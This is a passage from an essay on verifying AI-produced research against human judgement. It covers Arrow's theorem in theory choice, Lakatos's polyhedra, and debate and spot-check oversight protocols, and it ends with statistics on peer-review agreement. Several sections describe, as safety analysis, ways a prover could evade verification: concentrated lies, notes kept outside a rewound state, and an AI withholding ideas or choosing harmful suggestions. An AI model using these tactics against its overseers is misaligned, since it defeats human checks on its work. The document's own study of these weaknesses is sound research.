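Scientists do choose between theories, often sensibly, so at least one of Arrow's assumptions must fail in practice. They may usually compare only two theories at a time, as in most of Kuhn's examples, though Okasha noted that climate researchers compare many models at once. They could also accept accuracy as a dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. But real data contain errors, and a theory that fits the data as closely as possible tends to fit the errors too.

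Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejected the unrestricted domain because a rule doesn't need to handle rankings that can never occur. New data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria could in principle produce more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In a small model of science that Morreau built, at most 511 could arise.

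In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted this criticism but replied that an impossibility result might still hold on the smaller domain. He reported a partial answer from John Weymark, who works on social choice. If there are two criteria, neither allows ties, and the simplicity ranking is fixed, some rules do meet Arrow's other conditions. But any three theories still include a pair for which one criterion alone decides the ranking. For example, let A be the simplest theory and C the least simple. One permissible rule always puts C last, however well it fits the data, and lets fit decide between A and B. Neither criterion is a dictator overall under this rule.

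Morreau also proved a related impossibility result that requires less variety. It covers rules that must treat any two pairs of theories alike whenever the criteria rank them alike. If the theories under consideration show every possible pattern of rankings, such a rule again has a dictator or violates weak Pareto. He left open whether real science has that much variety. The result seems relevant to judging thousands of AI-written papers by one fixed rule, since those papers would differ from one another far more than a few rival theories do.

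Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's theorem by replacing rankings with scores, an idea he took from the economist Amartya Sen. Rankings show that one theory is simpler and the other more accurate, but not by how much. Bayesian statisticians multiply a theory's prior probability, meaning how plausible it was before the evidence, by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.1 for one theory, and 0.2 and 0.4 for another. The products are 0.06 and 0.08, so the second theory wins. If the evidence had a probability of 0.2 under the first theory, that theory's product would be 0.12 and it would win, although neither ranking would have changed. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule uses the sizes of the numbers.

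Stegenga objected that such numbers are rarely available. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but when biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. If scientists set the prior probabilities by considering simplicity, scope and fruitfulness, they need a rule for combining the three, and Arrow's problem arises again in choosing that rule. Okasha saw little real disagreement, since he had claimed only that the escape works in some cases. He had also granted that people can at best rank theories by fruitfulness, and cannot say how much more fruitful one is than another.

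Grades such as "good" and "fair" require less information than numerical scores. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades Ptolemy "good" for accuracy, "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity. Copernicus gets "good", "bad" and "very good" on the same criteria. The rule Boyer-Kassem favours compares the middle grades first. Both are "good", so it breaks the tie in favour of Ptolemy, whose grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins. With grades as input, infinitely many rules satisfy conditions much like Arrow's, but "good" must mean something comparable across criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that when people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's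 applies.

Okasha concluded that even a successful escape from Arrow's impossibility theorem leads back to Kuhn's view of theory choice, because many acceptable rules remain and nothing picks out one of them. So people could easily write thousands of verification predicates for importance, each with its own weights. A protocol built on any one of them might be sound for that predicate, but two sensible people could still disagree about whether a paper that passed was important.

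### Revising "polyhedron"

Mathematicians define their terms, but the definitions can change in the course of an argument, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos showed in *Proofs and Refutations*. Most of the book is a dialogue between a teacher and some students about a formula that Leonhard Euler proposed in the 1750s for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler claimed that every polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

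In the teacher's proof, we imagine that the surface is made of rubber, remove one face, and stretch the rest flat. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, and remove the triangles one by one from the outside until one is left. Neither drawing the diagonals nor removing the triangles changes V − E + F. For the last triangle it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the face removed at the start gives 2.

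The students then produce solids for which the formula fails:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

One student refuses to call the hollow cube a polyhedron. He says a polyhedron is a surface, and the hollow cube has two, one inside the other, each of which satisfies the formula. The picture frame has only one surface, so he needs a further clause about cross-sections to exclude it. Lakatos thought it better to find the step of the proof that failed. If you remove a face from the picture frame, you still can't stretch the rest flat, because of the hole through the middle. The hollow cube fails the same step because its two surfaces are separate. The proof therefore works for solids that pass this stretching test, which gives mathematicians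 a reason to treat them as a class.

Later mathematicians showed that a closed surface with h tunnels has V − E + F = 2 − 2h, as long as no face has a hole. The picture frame has one tunnel, which gives 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces without tunnels, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. The awkward cases had become examples of a more general theorem. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, by Bağçe and Başkent, opens with Henri Lebesgue's remark that mathematicians acquired the first important notions of topology by studying polyhedra.

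At every stage of this history, a patient person given a definition of "polyhedron" could check whether a particular solid was a counterexample. The definition changed, and the correct answers changed with it. This is different from a referee quietly relaxing the standard for a paper he likes, because revising the definition was a large part of the discovery. If a committee had frozen the meaning of "polyhedron" in 1750, it would have stopped authors from choosing convenient definitions, but also from finding better ones.

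Some revisions of a claim are plainly bad. Defining a polyhedron as a solid for which V − E + F is 2, for example, would make the formula true but useless. Mathematicians can usually recognise such tricks, but they have no formal rule for distinguishing a revision that improves a claim from one that only rescues it. There may not always be a right answer. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, quotes an exchange in which a student named Omega wants to discover the secret of "Eulerianness", the property of satisfying the formula. Another student, Zeta, answers that there is no reason to believe the term occurred in "God’s blueprint of the universe".

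### Research that people can only think about

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people mainly ask whether a clear numerical score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new, testable predictions, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, neither available experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

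On this definition, a question can stop being conceptual when somebody invents a test for it. A single paper can also contain both kinds of work. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of evaluation are so strong. That fits the proof of Euler's formula once the definitions are fixed, but choosing between two definitions of "polyhedron" looks conceptual by his standard.

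Some readers of the essay disputed the categories. One thought they were a distraction and that Carlsmith should have described a range from easy to hard verification instead. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but thought it important to explain what makes some work easier to verify, including experimental feedback and formal methods as two of the main factors. His answer seems right for anyone planning research, because they need to know why work is hard to verify, such as the lack of an experiment, to decide what to do next.

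The same reader suggested that experiments matter so much because they can settle disputes. In a field like biology, some people can see which idea is right from hints and indirect evidence, and they collect more and more direct evidence until the others have to accept the idea, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such way to settle a dispute, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can gain senior posts and hire others like themselves. If this is true, part of what people call good judgement in science depends on later evidence, which a conceptual field can't count on getting.

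Carlsmith thought people could plausibly test a conceptual claim from the discussion once an AI had presented it to them. A sceptical reader replied that even if developers trained an AI to produce insights that people can test, they would not know how many important points it was leaving out. Carlsmith answered that the same is true when people ask an AI for a better language model design. They can test each suggestion without knowing what else it could have suggested. But he was assuming the AI was not deliberately withholding ideas, and he accepted that the problem would be much harder if it were.

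### How long to wait

Lakatos later proposed a way to judge whole lines of research by what they lead to. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, he described a research programme as a "hard core" of laws that its members will not give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they are free to revise. A programme is progressive if it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. For instance, Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A programme degenerates if its members only adjust the belt to explain away facts that other people have found.

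Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected in 1970 that this standard has no practical force without a time limit. A programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover, and if its supporters may wait ten years, there is no clear reason why they may not wait eleven. Lakatos conceded that it can be rational to stick with a degenerating programme, provided its supporters admit how badly it is doing. He thought journals and funders could still refuse to support it, although they too would have to choose when.

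An idea can take almost a century to prove fruitful. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of the weight of a hydrogen atom. Chlorine seemed to refute him, because careful measurements put its atomic weight at about 35.5. Around 1913 chemists realised that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights. Roughly three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. A judge who assessed Prout's idea after fifty or even ninety years would have ruled against it.

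Counting citations would not remove the wait to learn whether a paper is fruitful. In 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in a paper that quantum mechanics is incomplete. The paper's citations rose sharply only decades later, after John Bell had built his 1964 theorem on it, so citations can lag well behind the work that a paper makes possible. It is hard to say how common such delays are, because nobody can count the papers that have yet to be recognized.

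Early reactions may still be a fair guide to most papers, but a guarantee has to cover the exceptions too. Fruitfulness resembles a test that McCarthy allowed in 1956, which eventually confirms a correct solution but may run forever on a wrong one. If people have agreed on what kinds of later work count, enough of it will show that a result was fruitful, but a lack of it after twenty years leaves the question open. A time limit would make the test always finish. "Led to a working drug within fifteen years" is a well-defined predicate, but it gives the wrong answer for a result that leads to one in year sixteen. It also doesn't help anyone who has to decide this year, because the evidence does not exist yet and faster computers would not supply it.

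### An honesty test

Suppose an AI system writes a paper proposing a new honesty test for AI models. The test puts a model in 2,000 situations where lying would help it finish a task, and counts how often it lies. The paper claims that the test measures what matters. Other researchers can rerun the test and confirm the scores, but that isn't enough to confirm the claim.

A company that runs a customer helpline may consider everyday falsehoods most important, while a researcher who fears that AI systems will deceive their developers may be more concerned with rare, well-planned lies. Both might want a test that is realistic, covers many situations and is hard to train for. If three rival tests ranked on these criteria in the same pattern as theories A, B and C, any of them could be the winner in the paper, depending on which two were compared first.

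The claim also depends on the meaning of "honesty", which may change much as the meaning of "polyhedron" did. If the test counts false statements, it penalizes a model for repeating a common mistake that it could not have detected. The test could count only statements that contradict what the model believes, but this requires a way to find out what it believes. A model might also mislead people using only true statements, or say false things because a user asked it to play a villain in a story. Each case is a reason to revise the definition, and each revision changes which models pass. Some revisions would improve the test, but others might happen to excuse the model that wrote the paper, and a reviewer would have no rule for telling them apart.

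Finally, the test matters only if it later helps people build and choose honest systems. Researchers could make this precise by predicting that models with high scores will deceive their users less often than other models over the next five years. That prediction could be checked if people detected the deceptions, but not in time for a developer who must decide next month whether to release a model.

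## Letting human judgement define the correct answer

A reviewer who has no rule for telling a good honesty test from a bad one can still answer narrower questions, such as whether one of the test's 2,000 situations is realistic. Some complexity theorists have built protocols around this ability. They define the correct answer to the larger question as the one a procedure would give by asking a person narrow questions. This sets a fixed standard of correctness without requiring a definition of "realistic".

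### A procedure that consults a judge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wrote in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the classical methods for checking powerful provers "apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions". Drafting a legal contract is one of their examples of a task without such a definition. Whether a clause is right depends on how a person would read it, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But a developer training an AI to write contracts can't afford to have lawyers read every page of every draft.

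Brown-Cohen and colleagues divide such a task into a procedure, M, and an oracle, O. M is a complete set of instructions, possibly in ordinary language. O is a black box that answers yes or no to any query from M. It usually stands for human judgement, but it can also stand for other outside information, such as web search results. The correct answer to a question x is defined as Mᴼ(x), the output of M on x when O answers M's queries.

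Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. M could have an AI search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results with a particular statistical model. Most of this is mechanical, but whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so M queries O.

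The definition of NP changes only in that the predicate R may consult O. The answer to x is yes if and only if some short enough w satisfies Rᴼ(x, w). For example, w could be a research plan with a justification for each step, and R could consist of asking the judge whether each step is clearly correct. O is fixed before the provers start to argue, so every claim is already true or false by then, as soundness requires. In the simplest version of the model, O must also give the same answer to the same question every time, regardless of what it was asked before.

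### Why the classical proof stops working

A theorem relativises if it stays true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise because of the last step of its proof. In the earlier example, the verifier caught a false count for "A or B" by calculating p(5, 7), the value of the formula's polynomial at two numbers that stand for neither true nor false.

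We can replace "A or B" with "the judge would call the study sound", where A means the study is randomised and B means it lasted six weeks. A prover claims that the judge would approve three of the four possible kinds of study. The exchange can start as before, but at the end the verifier needs the judge's verdict on a study with A = 5 and B = 7. No such study exists, so a person can't give one.

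The verifier could work out a value by turning the judge's verdicts into a polynomial. It would multiply each of the four verdicts by a polynomial that equals 1 for that kind of study and 0 for the other three, then add the results. But this needs all four verdicts, and with 30 features instead of two it would need more than a billion. A verifier with all the verdicts could do the count itself and would not need a prover. A written formula avoids this work because anyone can put 5 and 7 straight into it.

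### A claim that one prover cannot prove

The failure of one proof doesn't show that a theorem is false, since there might be another proof. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that no other proof exists for a random oracle, which answers each possible question as if someone had tossed a fair coin for it in advance and written down the result.

Suppose a prover claims that O answers yes to an odd number of the roughly one billion 30-bit questions. A computer with very little memory could check this by asking every question and tracking whether the count of yes answers so far is odd or even. The problem is therefore in PSPACE relative to O.

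A verifier that can ask only 1,000 questions cannot check the claim, however clever the prover's explanation is. Suppose two judges give the same answer to every question but one. Then if the first says yes an odd number of times, the second says yes an even number of times. Suppose also that the verifier accepts the true claim about the first judge with probability above 2/3. A dishonest prover can send the same messages about the second judge, and the verifier can detect the difference only if it asks the one question on which the judges disagree. If they disagree on a typical question, the chance that the verifier asks it is less than one in a million. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one, which breaks soundness.

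Chang and colleagues proved that this defeats every verifier for almost all oracles. Their result refuted the hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one, because IP = PSPACE is true without an oracle but false for almost all oracles. For complexity theorists, this was a warning against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random oracles. Using interactive proofs with a human judge raises the opposite concern, because it would mean applying a theorem about ordinary computation to a setting with an oracle.

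Human judgement is not random, and the theorem does hold for some oracles. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) starts by constructing one. People's judgements may have enough structure for a single prover to exploit, but nobody has described that structure in a form a proof could use. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has therefore argued that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This seems a sensible rule of thumb for protocols with human judges, though someone may find a useful exception.

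### Two provers who disagree

A second prover makes the claim about a billion questions easy to check. Prover A says that O answers yes to an odd number of them, and prover B says that A is wrong. The verifier asks A to divide the questions into two halves and state whether the count is odd or even in each. If A's original claim is false, at least one of the new claims is false too. B picks a false one, and A has to divide that half the same way.

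After 30 rounds, A is defending a claim about O's answer to a single question, and the verifier puts only that question to the judge, instead of a billion. If A's original claim was false, an honest B can always steer the debate to a false claim about one of O's answers. If it was true, an honest A makes only true statements, and B finds nothing to attack.

The same method works for any procedure M. A states what M's memory would contain halfway through, and B chooses the half in which it thinks A has made a mistake. For a procedure with a million steps, 20 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step. The verifier checks that step, consulting the judge if M does so there. The judge receives only ordinary questions that M might have asked, so nobody needs the judge's opinion of a study with A = 5.

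In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They showed that when two provers with unlimited computing power compete, a polynomial-time verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and this holds for every oracle. The second prover finds where a false claim fails, which the classical proof used polynomials to do.

### Debate with limited computing power

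Real AI systems have limited computing power, but in the original version of debate, an honest prover might need exponentially more computation than it took to solve the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this with protocols they call doubly efficient. If M takes T steps, an honest prover needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions to the judge stays constant however large T is.

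In their most powerful protocol for a judge with fixed answers, A produces a record of everything M does, B names the line where it sees a mistake, and the verifier checks only that line. To stop A from rewriting the record once it knows which line B has picked, the verifier questions separate copies of A that cannot communicate. If A is an AI model, the verifier can do this by running the model again without the earlier messages.

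People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed judges who say yes to each question with some fixed probability. In the caffeine example, A might leave out a study and estimate that 3/4 of people would say it has a clear flaw. If B disputes this, the verifier shows the study to several human raters. A wins if the share who say it has a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

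Here the number of questions depends on how sensitive M is to the judge. M is K-Lipschitz if small shifts in the judge's probabilities change the probability that M outputs yes by at most K times the largest shift. If K = 2, a judge who becomes one percentage point more likely to say yes to every question can change M's probability of outputting yes by at most two points. The protocol uses a number of questions proportional to K². This number is "constant" because it doesn't grow as the work gets longer, but it can be large in practice. With the constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give, the verifier would draw about 20 million answers even for K = 1. They also proved the theorem in Lean with different constants, and smaller ones may be possible.

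The theorems also cover cases where the AI proposes the solution itself. Suppose A writes a research plan and justifies every step. If a person could in principle check the whole argument given enough time, two competing provers can reduce the person's work to checking a few steps. The theorems don't help when the AI reaches the right answer without an argument that a person could check.

The provers also have to know what the judge would say. In the theorems, A and B can consult O as often as they like, which in practice means predicting human answers from what they learned in training. People answer only the verifier's questions, and only during training. Once the system is in use, users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

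### Spot checks and robust computations

Debate guarantees the right result only if at least one prover argues honestly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, thought this condition might be unrealistic. The two AI models need similar abilities, and training has to give one of them an incentive to tell the truth. If both defend the same false answer, neither will expose it.

No protocol with a single prover can save the verifier much work on every possible procedure. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this for random oracles in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For some procedures that take t steps, the number of questions the verifier asks must grow as fast as t. Allowing many rounds of interaction does not help, nor does requiring soundness only against provers with limited computing power.

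The proof allows for procedures whose output does not depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a computation is 5% robust, a prover who claims a wrong output needs a record in which more than 5% of the answers are false. If the verifier picks one answer at random and puts the question to the judge, the chance of missing a false answer is below 95%. With 59 independent checks, the chance that all of them miss is below 0.95⁵⁹, which is less than 5%, however long the record is. With 539 checks, it is below one in a trillion.

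These checks would be worthless if the prover could choose its answers after seeing which ones the verifier picked, since it could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. The most efficient protocol that Chen and colleagues built for robust computations prevents this as follows:

1. The prover runs M and records every question and answer.
2. It uses a cryptographic hash to condense the record into a short string, which it sends to the verifier. It can't feasibly change the record afterwards without the string giving it away.
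3. It proves that a record matching the string leads M to the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the questions to the judge. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

The third step can use a standard cryptographic proof, even though such proofs don't relativise, because the record already contains all the answers. Working out what M does with them is an ordinary computation without an oracle. Human judgement matters only in the last step, where the verifier samples it directly. Chen and colleagues also have protocols that work without cryptography, but with these the verifier needs more time and sometimes more questions.

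Robustness depends on the case as well as the procedure. Imagine that M asks 1,000 questions and outputs yes if more than 500 answers are yes:

| True yes answers | False answers needed to change the output | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 300 | 9 |
| 510 | 10 | 299 |
| 501 | 1 | Nearly all 1,000 |

Clear verdicts are therefore cheap to check, and close ones may cost as much as running the whole procedure.

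Chen and colleagues argue that procedures that rely on people should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. They suggest redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered mistakes, but it may not help against a prover who concentrates its lies. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if the judge approves every one. If one passage is bad, the prover needs one false answer in 10,000, and 59 random checks have only about a 0.6% chance of finding it. If M asks 101 people about each passage, the prover needs 51 false answers out of 1,010,000, which is an even smaller share. Debate handles such a contract much better because an honest opponent can point to the bad passage.

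Chen and colleagues found another special case in which one question is enough. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any number, not just 0 and 1. A database can be turned into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for a person's judgement.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replaced the hash with rewinding, which people can do to AI systems but not to each other. A verifier that controls the computer on which the prover runs can save the prover's state, ask for one entry of the record, restore the saved state and ask for another. The prover has no memory of the first request, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. This has the same effect as making the prover write down the whole record in advance. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere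 that the verifier does not rewind.

The protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. This may matter more now because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. Guan and colleagues cite AI-generated results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard SAT is. They also cite an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results are correct.

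The test of the protocol used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It was right for 59.4% of random selections of pixels. M showed it many selections from one image and output whether more than half of its guesses were a particular digit. The largest version of M asked the judge 2²⁶ questions (about 67 million). To keep the chance of accepting a wrong output below one in a trillion, the verifier needed a median of about 76 questions at most sizes and 80 at the largest. It needed so few because the computations were about 30% robust.

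The experiment shows that the number of questions can stay almost constant while the computation grows by a factor of 260,000, but it is a weak test of anything else. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the procedure was fairly robust and gave the right digit, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated these majorities just as well without a prover, by sampling about as many guesses. The protocol becomes useful when M does something more complicated with the answers, such as using earlier answers to choose later questions. For the largest computations, the prover also took about 60 times as long as running them directly, though the comparison would look better if a slow and expensive judge answered each question.

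### What an accepted answer means

All these protocols give the same kind of guarantee: if the verifier accepts the answer y, then y = Mᴼ(x), except with some small probability. In other words, y is what the specified procedure would output if the specified judge answered its questions. The conditions differ:

| Protocol | Condition on M | Questions to the judge | Assumption about the provers |
|---|---|---|---|
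| Debate, fixed answers | A person could check each step | A constant number | One of the two argues honestly |
| Debate, varying answers | K-Lipschitz | Proportional to K² | One of the two argues honestly |
| One prover with a hash | ε-robust | Proportional to 1/ε | The prover can't break the cryptography |
| One prover with rewinding | ε-robust | Proportional to 1/ε | The prover keeps no memory outside the saved state |

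The guarantee does not cover whether the judge is right, because honesty in this protocol means accurately reporting what people would say. In the experiment with digits, the protocol would have certified a wrong majority as reliably as a right one. In the caffeine example, suppose most raters overlook a common statistical mistake. A prover that detects the mistake still has to predict that they will overlook it, because it loses if its estimate is too far from their verdicts.

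The specification gap therefore remains, but it now has two sources. M may leave out something that matters, and O may answer M's queries badly. Whether real judges are consistent enough to act as an oracle is a separate, empirical question.

A procedure for judging importance is easy to write. M could query one referee about whether the paper is important and output the reply. The theorems apply to this M but are no use, because the verifier could query the referee directly. They save effort only when M breaks a large question into many small ones. Somebody then has to choose the small questions and decide how to combine the answers, for instance how much weight to give simplicity against scope. Kuhn argued that reasonable scientists can disagree about such choices, and different choices give a different M.

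Developers could try leaving the choice to the AI. In a second version of the caffeine example, the AI proposes its own plan for answering the question, and M checks that every step has a clearly correct justification before carrying out the plan. This may work well for caffeine, where competent plans should mostly agree. When the question is whether a paper is important, the judge might approve one plan that favours elegant papers and another that favours useful ones. A claim in NP needs only one w that passes, so the AI could use the first plan to prove that a paper is important and the second to prove that it isn't. Both proofs would be sound, but each would show only that some plan the judge accepts leads to that verdict.

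*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, accepts this limit. It says that current theorems guarantee nothing where no perfect answer exists, and that "the debate could output anything". It lists research advice among the tasks that have no uniquely verifiable solution. The concern is that an AI could choose from many plausible suggestions the ones that serve a harmful purpose of its own. The agenda asks researchers to look for weaker guarantees, such as a proof that a debate returns the model's honest best guess.

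### Reflection as the standard

If people's actual verdicts are a poor standard, perhaps the verdicts they would reach under better conditions could replace them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, takes the view that a right answer can still exist when people answer badly because they are biased, lack expertise or can't think through a problem that is too large. It suggests that the right answer is the one a person would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium.

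This definition is attractive because it doesn't reduce importance to a formula and it lets people be wrong about what matters to them. It might cover Wentworth's refrigerator, since his long-term values could be the ones he would endorse after enough thought. But Irving and Askell said it was unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, and they expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after reaching it.

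The theorems are also about procedures that consult an actual judge, so it isn't enough to define the correct answer as what a person would say after a thousand years of thought, because nobody can ask them. To use idealised reflection as a standard, someone has to turn it into a procedure in which a real person can answer each question.

Paul Christiano has proposed something close to this. Suppose a person has an hour to answer a question and can pass parts of it to copies of herself, who each have an hour and can do the same. If everyone passes on ten parts for five levels, the answer draws on 111,111 hours of thought, or more than 50 working years. Nobody could run this with real people on every question, but it fits the oracle model well. A says what each of the ten copies would answer, B names the answer it disputes, and they do the same for the disputed answer. After five rounds, a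 real person has to do only one hour of work.

Such a debate could establish what this imaginary organisation would conclude, but not how the organisation ought to work. To judge whether a paper is important, the person at the top has to decide which smaller questions importance depends on, and another person might choose different ones. Someone also has to choose the person, the number of levels and the information everybody starts with. M has to include all these choices, and any of them could change the verdict.

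Extra time doesn't necessarily make the choices matter less. In the earlier example, theory A beats B on most criteria, B beats C, and C beats A. Someone who prefers A may switch to C after considering it, then to B, and then back to A. If she keeps doing this, there is no answer she would give after unlimited thought. Stopping her after a thousand comparisons would produce an answer, but it would depend on where she started and when she had to stop.

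Irving and Askell hoped that when people disagree or remain uncertain, an AI could usually fall back on doing nothing until they had thought further. That is reasonable when a decision might be catastrophic, but it is less helpful to someone who can fund only one of three research projects this year, since waiting also has downsides and may not end the disagreement.

Fruitfulness is also harder to judge because thought can't always replace evidence. A chemist in 1860 with every book in print and unlimited time to think could have suspected that chlorine was a mixture of atoms with different weights, but could not have confirmed it. If the procedure also allows experiments, it has to specify which ones and for how long, and someone has to run them before there is an answer to check.

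## Whether judgements of research meet the theorems' conditions

The protocols for checking an AI's work against human judgement treat the judge as an oracle. Anyone who relies on them for a verdict about research needs reason to think that human reviewers, and the way M combines their answers, meet these conditions:

- The answers come from a stable source. Reviewers may disagree with one another, but the probability of a yes to a given question has to stay fixed.
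- The questions make sense out of context, so a person can answer one without studying the whole case.
- The verdict does not hinge on a few answers, unless an opponent can find the ones that matter.
- Reviewers make no systematic error. The guarantees hold even if they do, but the verdict may then be consistent and false.

### How often reviewers agree

The organisers of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference in Leike's example, have twice measured how consistently two committees judge the same papers. In 2014 they split the reviewers into two committees and sent both of them about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

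The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees that each paper had a second copy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), which matches the 77% agreement that Leike cited. Two committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

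The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, partly by how much each paper would interest a broad audience. Only three papers were on both lists, and random choice would have put about one there. Choosing the best papers is closer to judging importance than deciding which papers are good enough is, so this result is discouraging for anyone who wants a stable verdict on importance.

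Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Some disputes had a right answer, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The replies covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and those who replied may have been unusually diligent.

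There seems to have been no third experiment. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, treats these two as the only direct measurements and tries to estimate the same quantity from public scores at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. His statistical model separates a paper's quality from the noise in its reviews, then simulates two committees. For 2017 to 2025 he estimates that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. The true figure may be higher, because the method gave 21.9% when he checked it against the 2021 experiment, where the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors did not withdraw.

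Reviewers of grant proposals may agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and collected ratings of 25 applications from 43 reviewers. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. NIH slides on this research (2017) give agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they discussed the applications in panels. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so a funder who saw only one panel could have mistaken its members' agreement for evidence that they were right.

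A larger study, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. It measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. The average of three reviewers' scores for overall impact had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. But the NIH had eventually funded all 48 proposals, so they were probably more alike than a normal batch, which lowers the measured reliability.

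Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, avoided that problem by using almost 135,000 reviews from the ordinary work of four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. Very little of the disagreement came from reviewers who regularly differed from the others, so replacing those reviewers would not have helped much. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European Union grant programme, found generally very high agreement among reviewers, even before they met to discuss the proposals. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may explain part of this agreement.

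Disagreement on this scale does not necessarily break the theorems, because one version of debate allows for judges whose answers vary. The oracle can be a whole pool of reviewers, and a verifier can estimate the share who would call a proposal significant by asking more of them. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reviews for the Norwegian Research Council had a reliability of r = 0.23. It would take 11 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and 64 to reach 0.95. With reviews this noisy, each question needs many reviewers, so the protocols save less work.

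It is harder to tell whether the pool stays the same. The committees of 2014 disagreed among themselves about as often as those of 2021, but the two years' reviewers could still have had different standards and favoured different papers. If they did, the same M would give different correct answers in different years.

### Judging one part at a time

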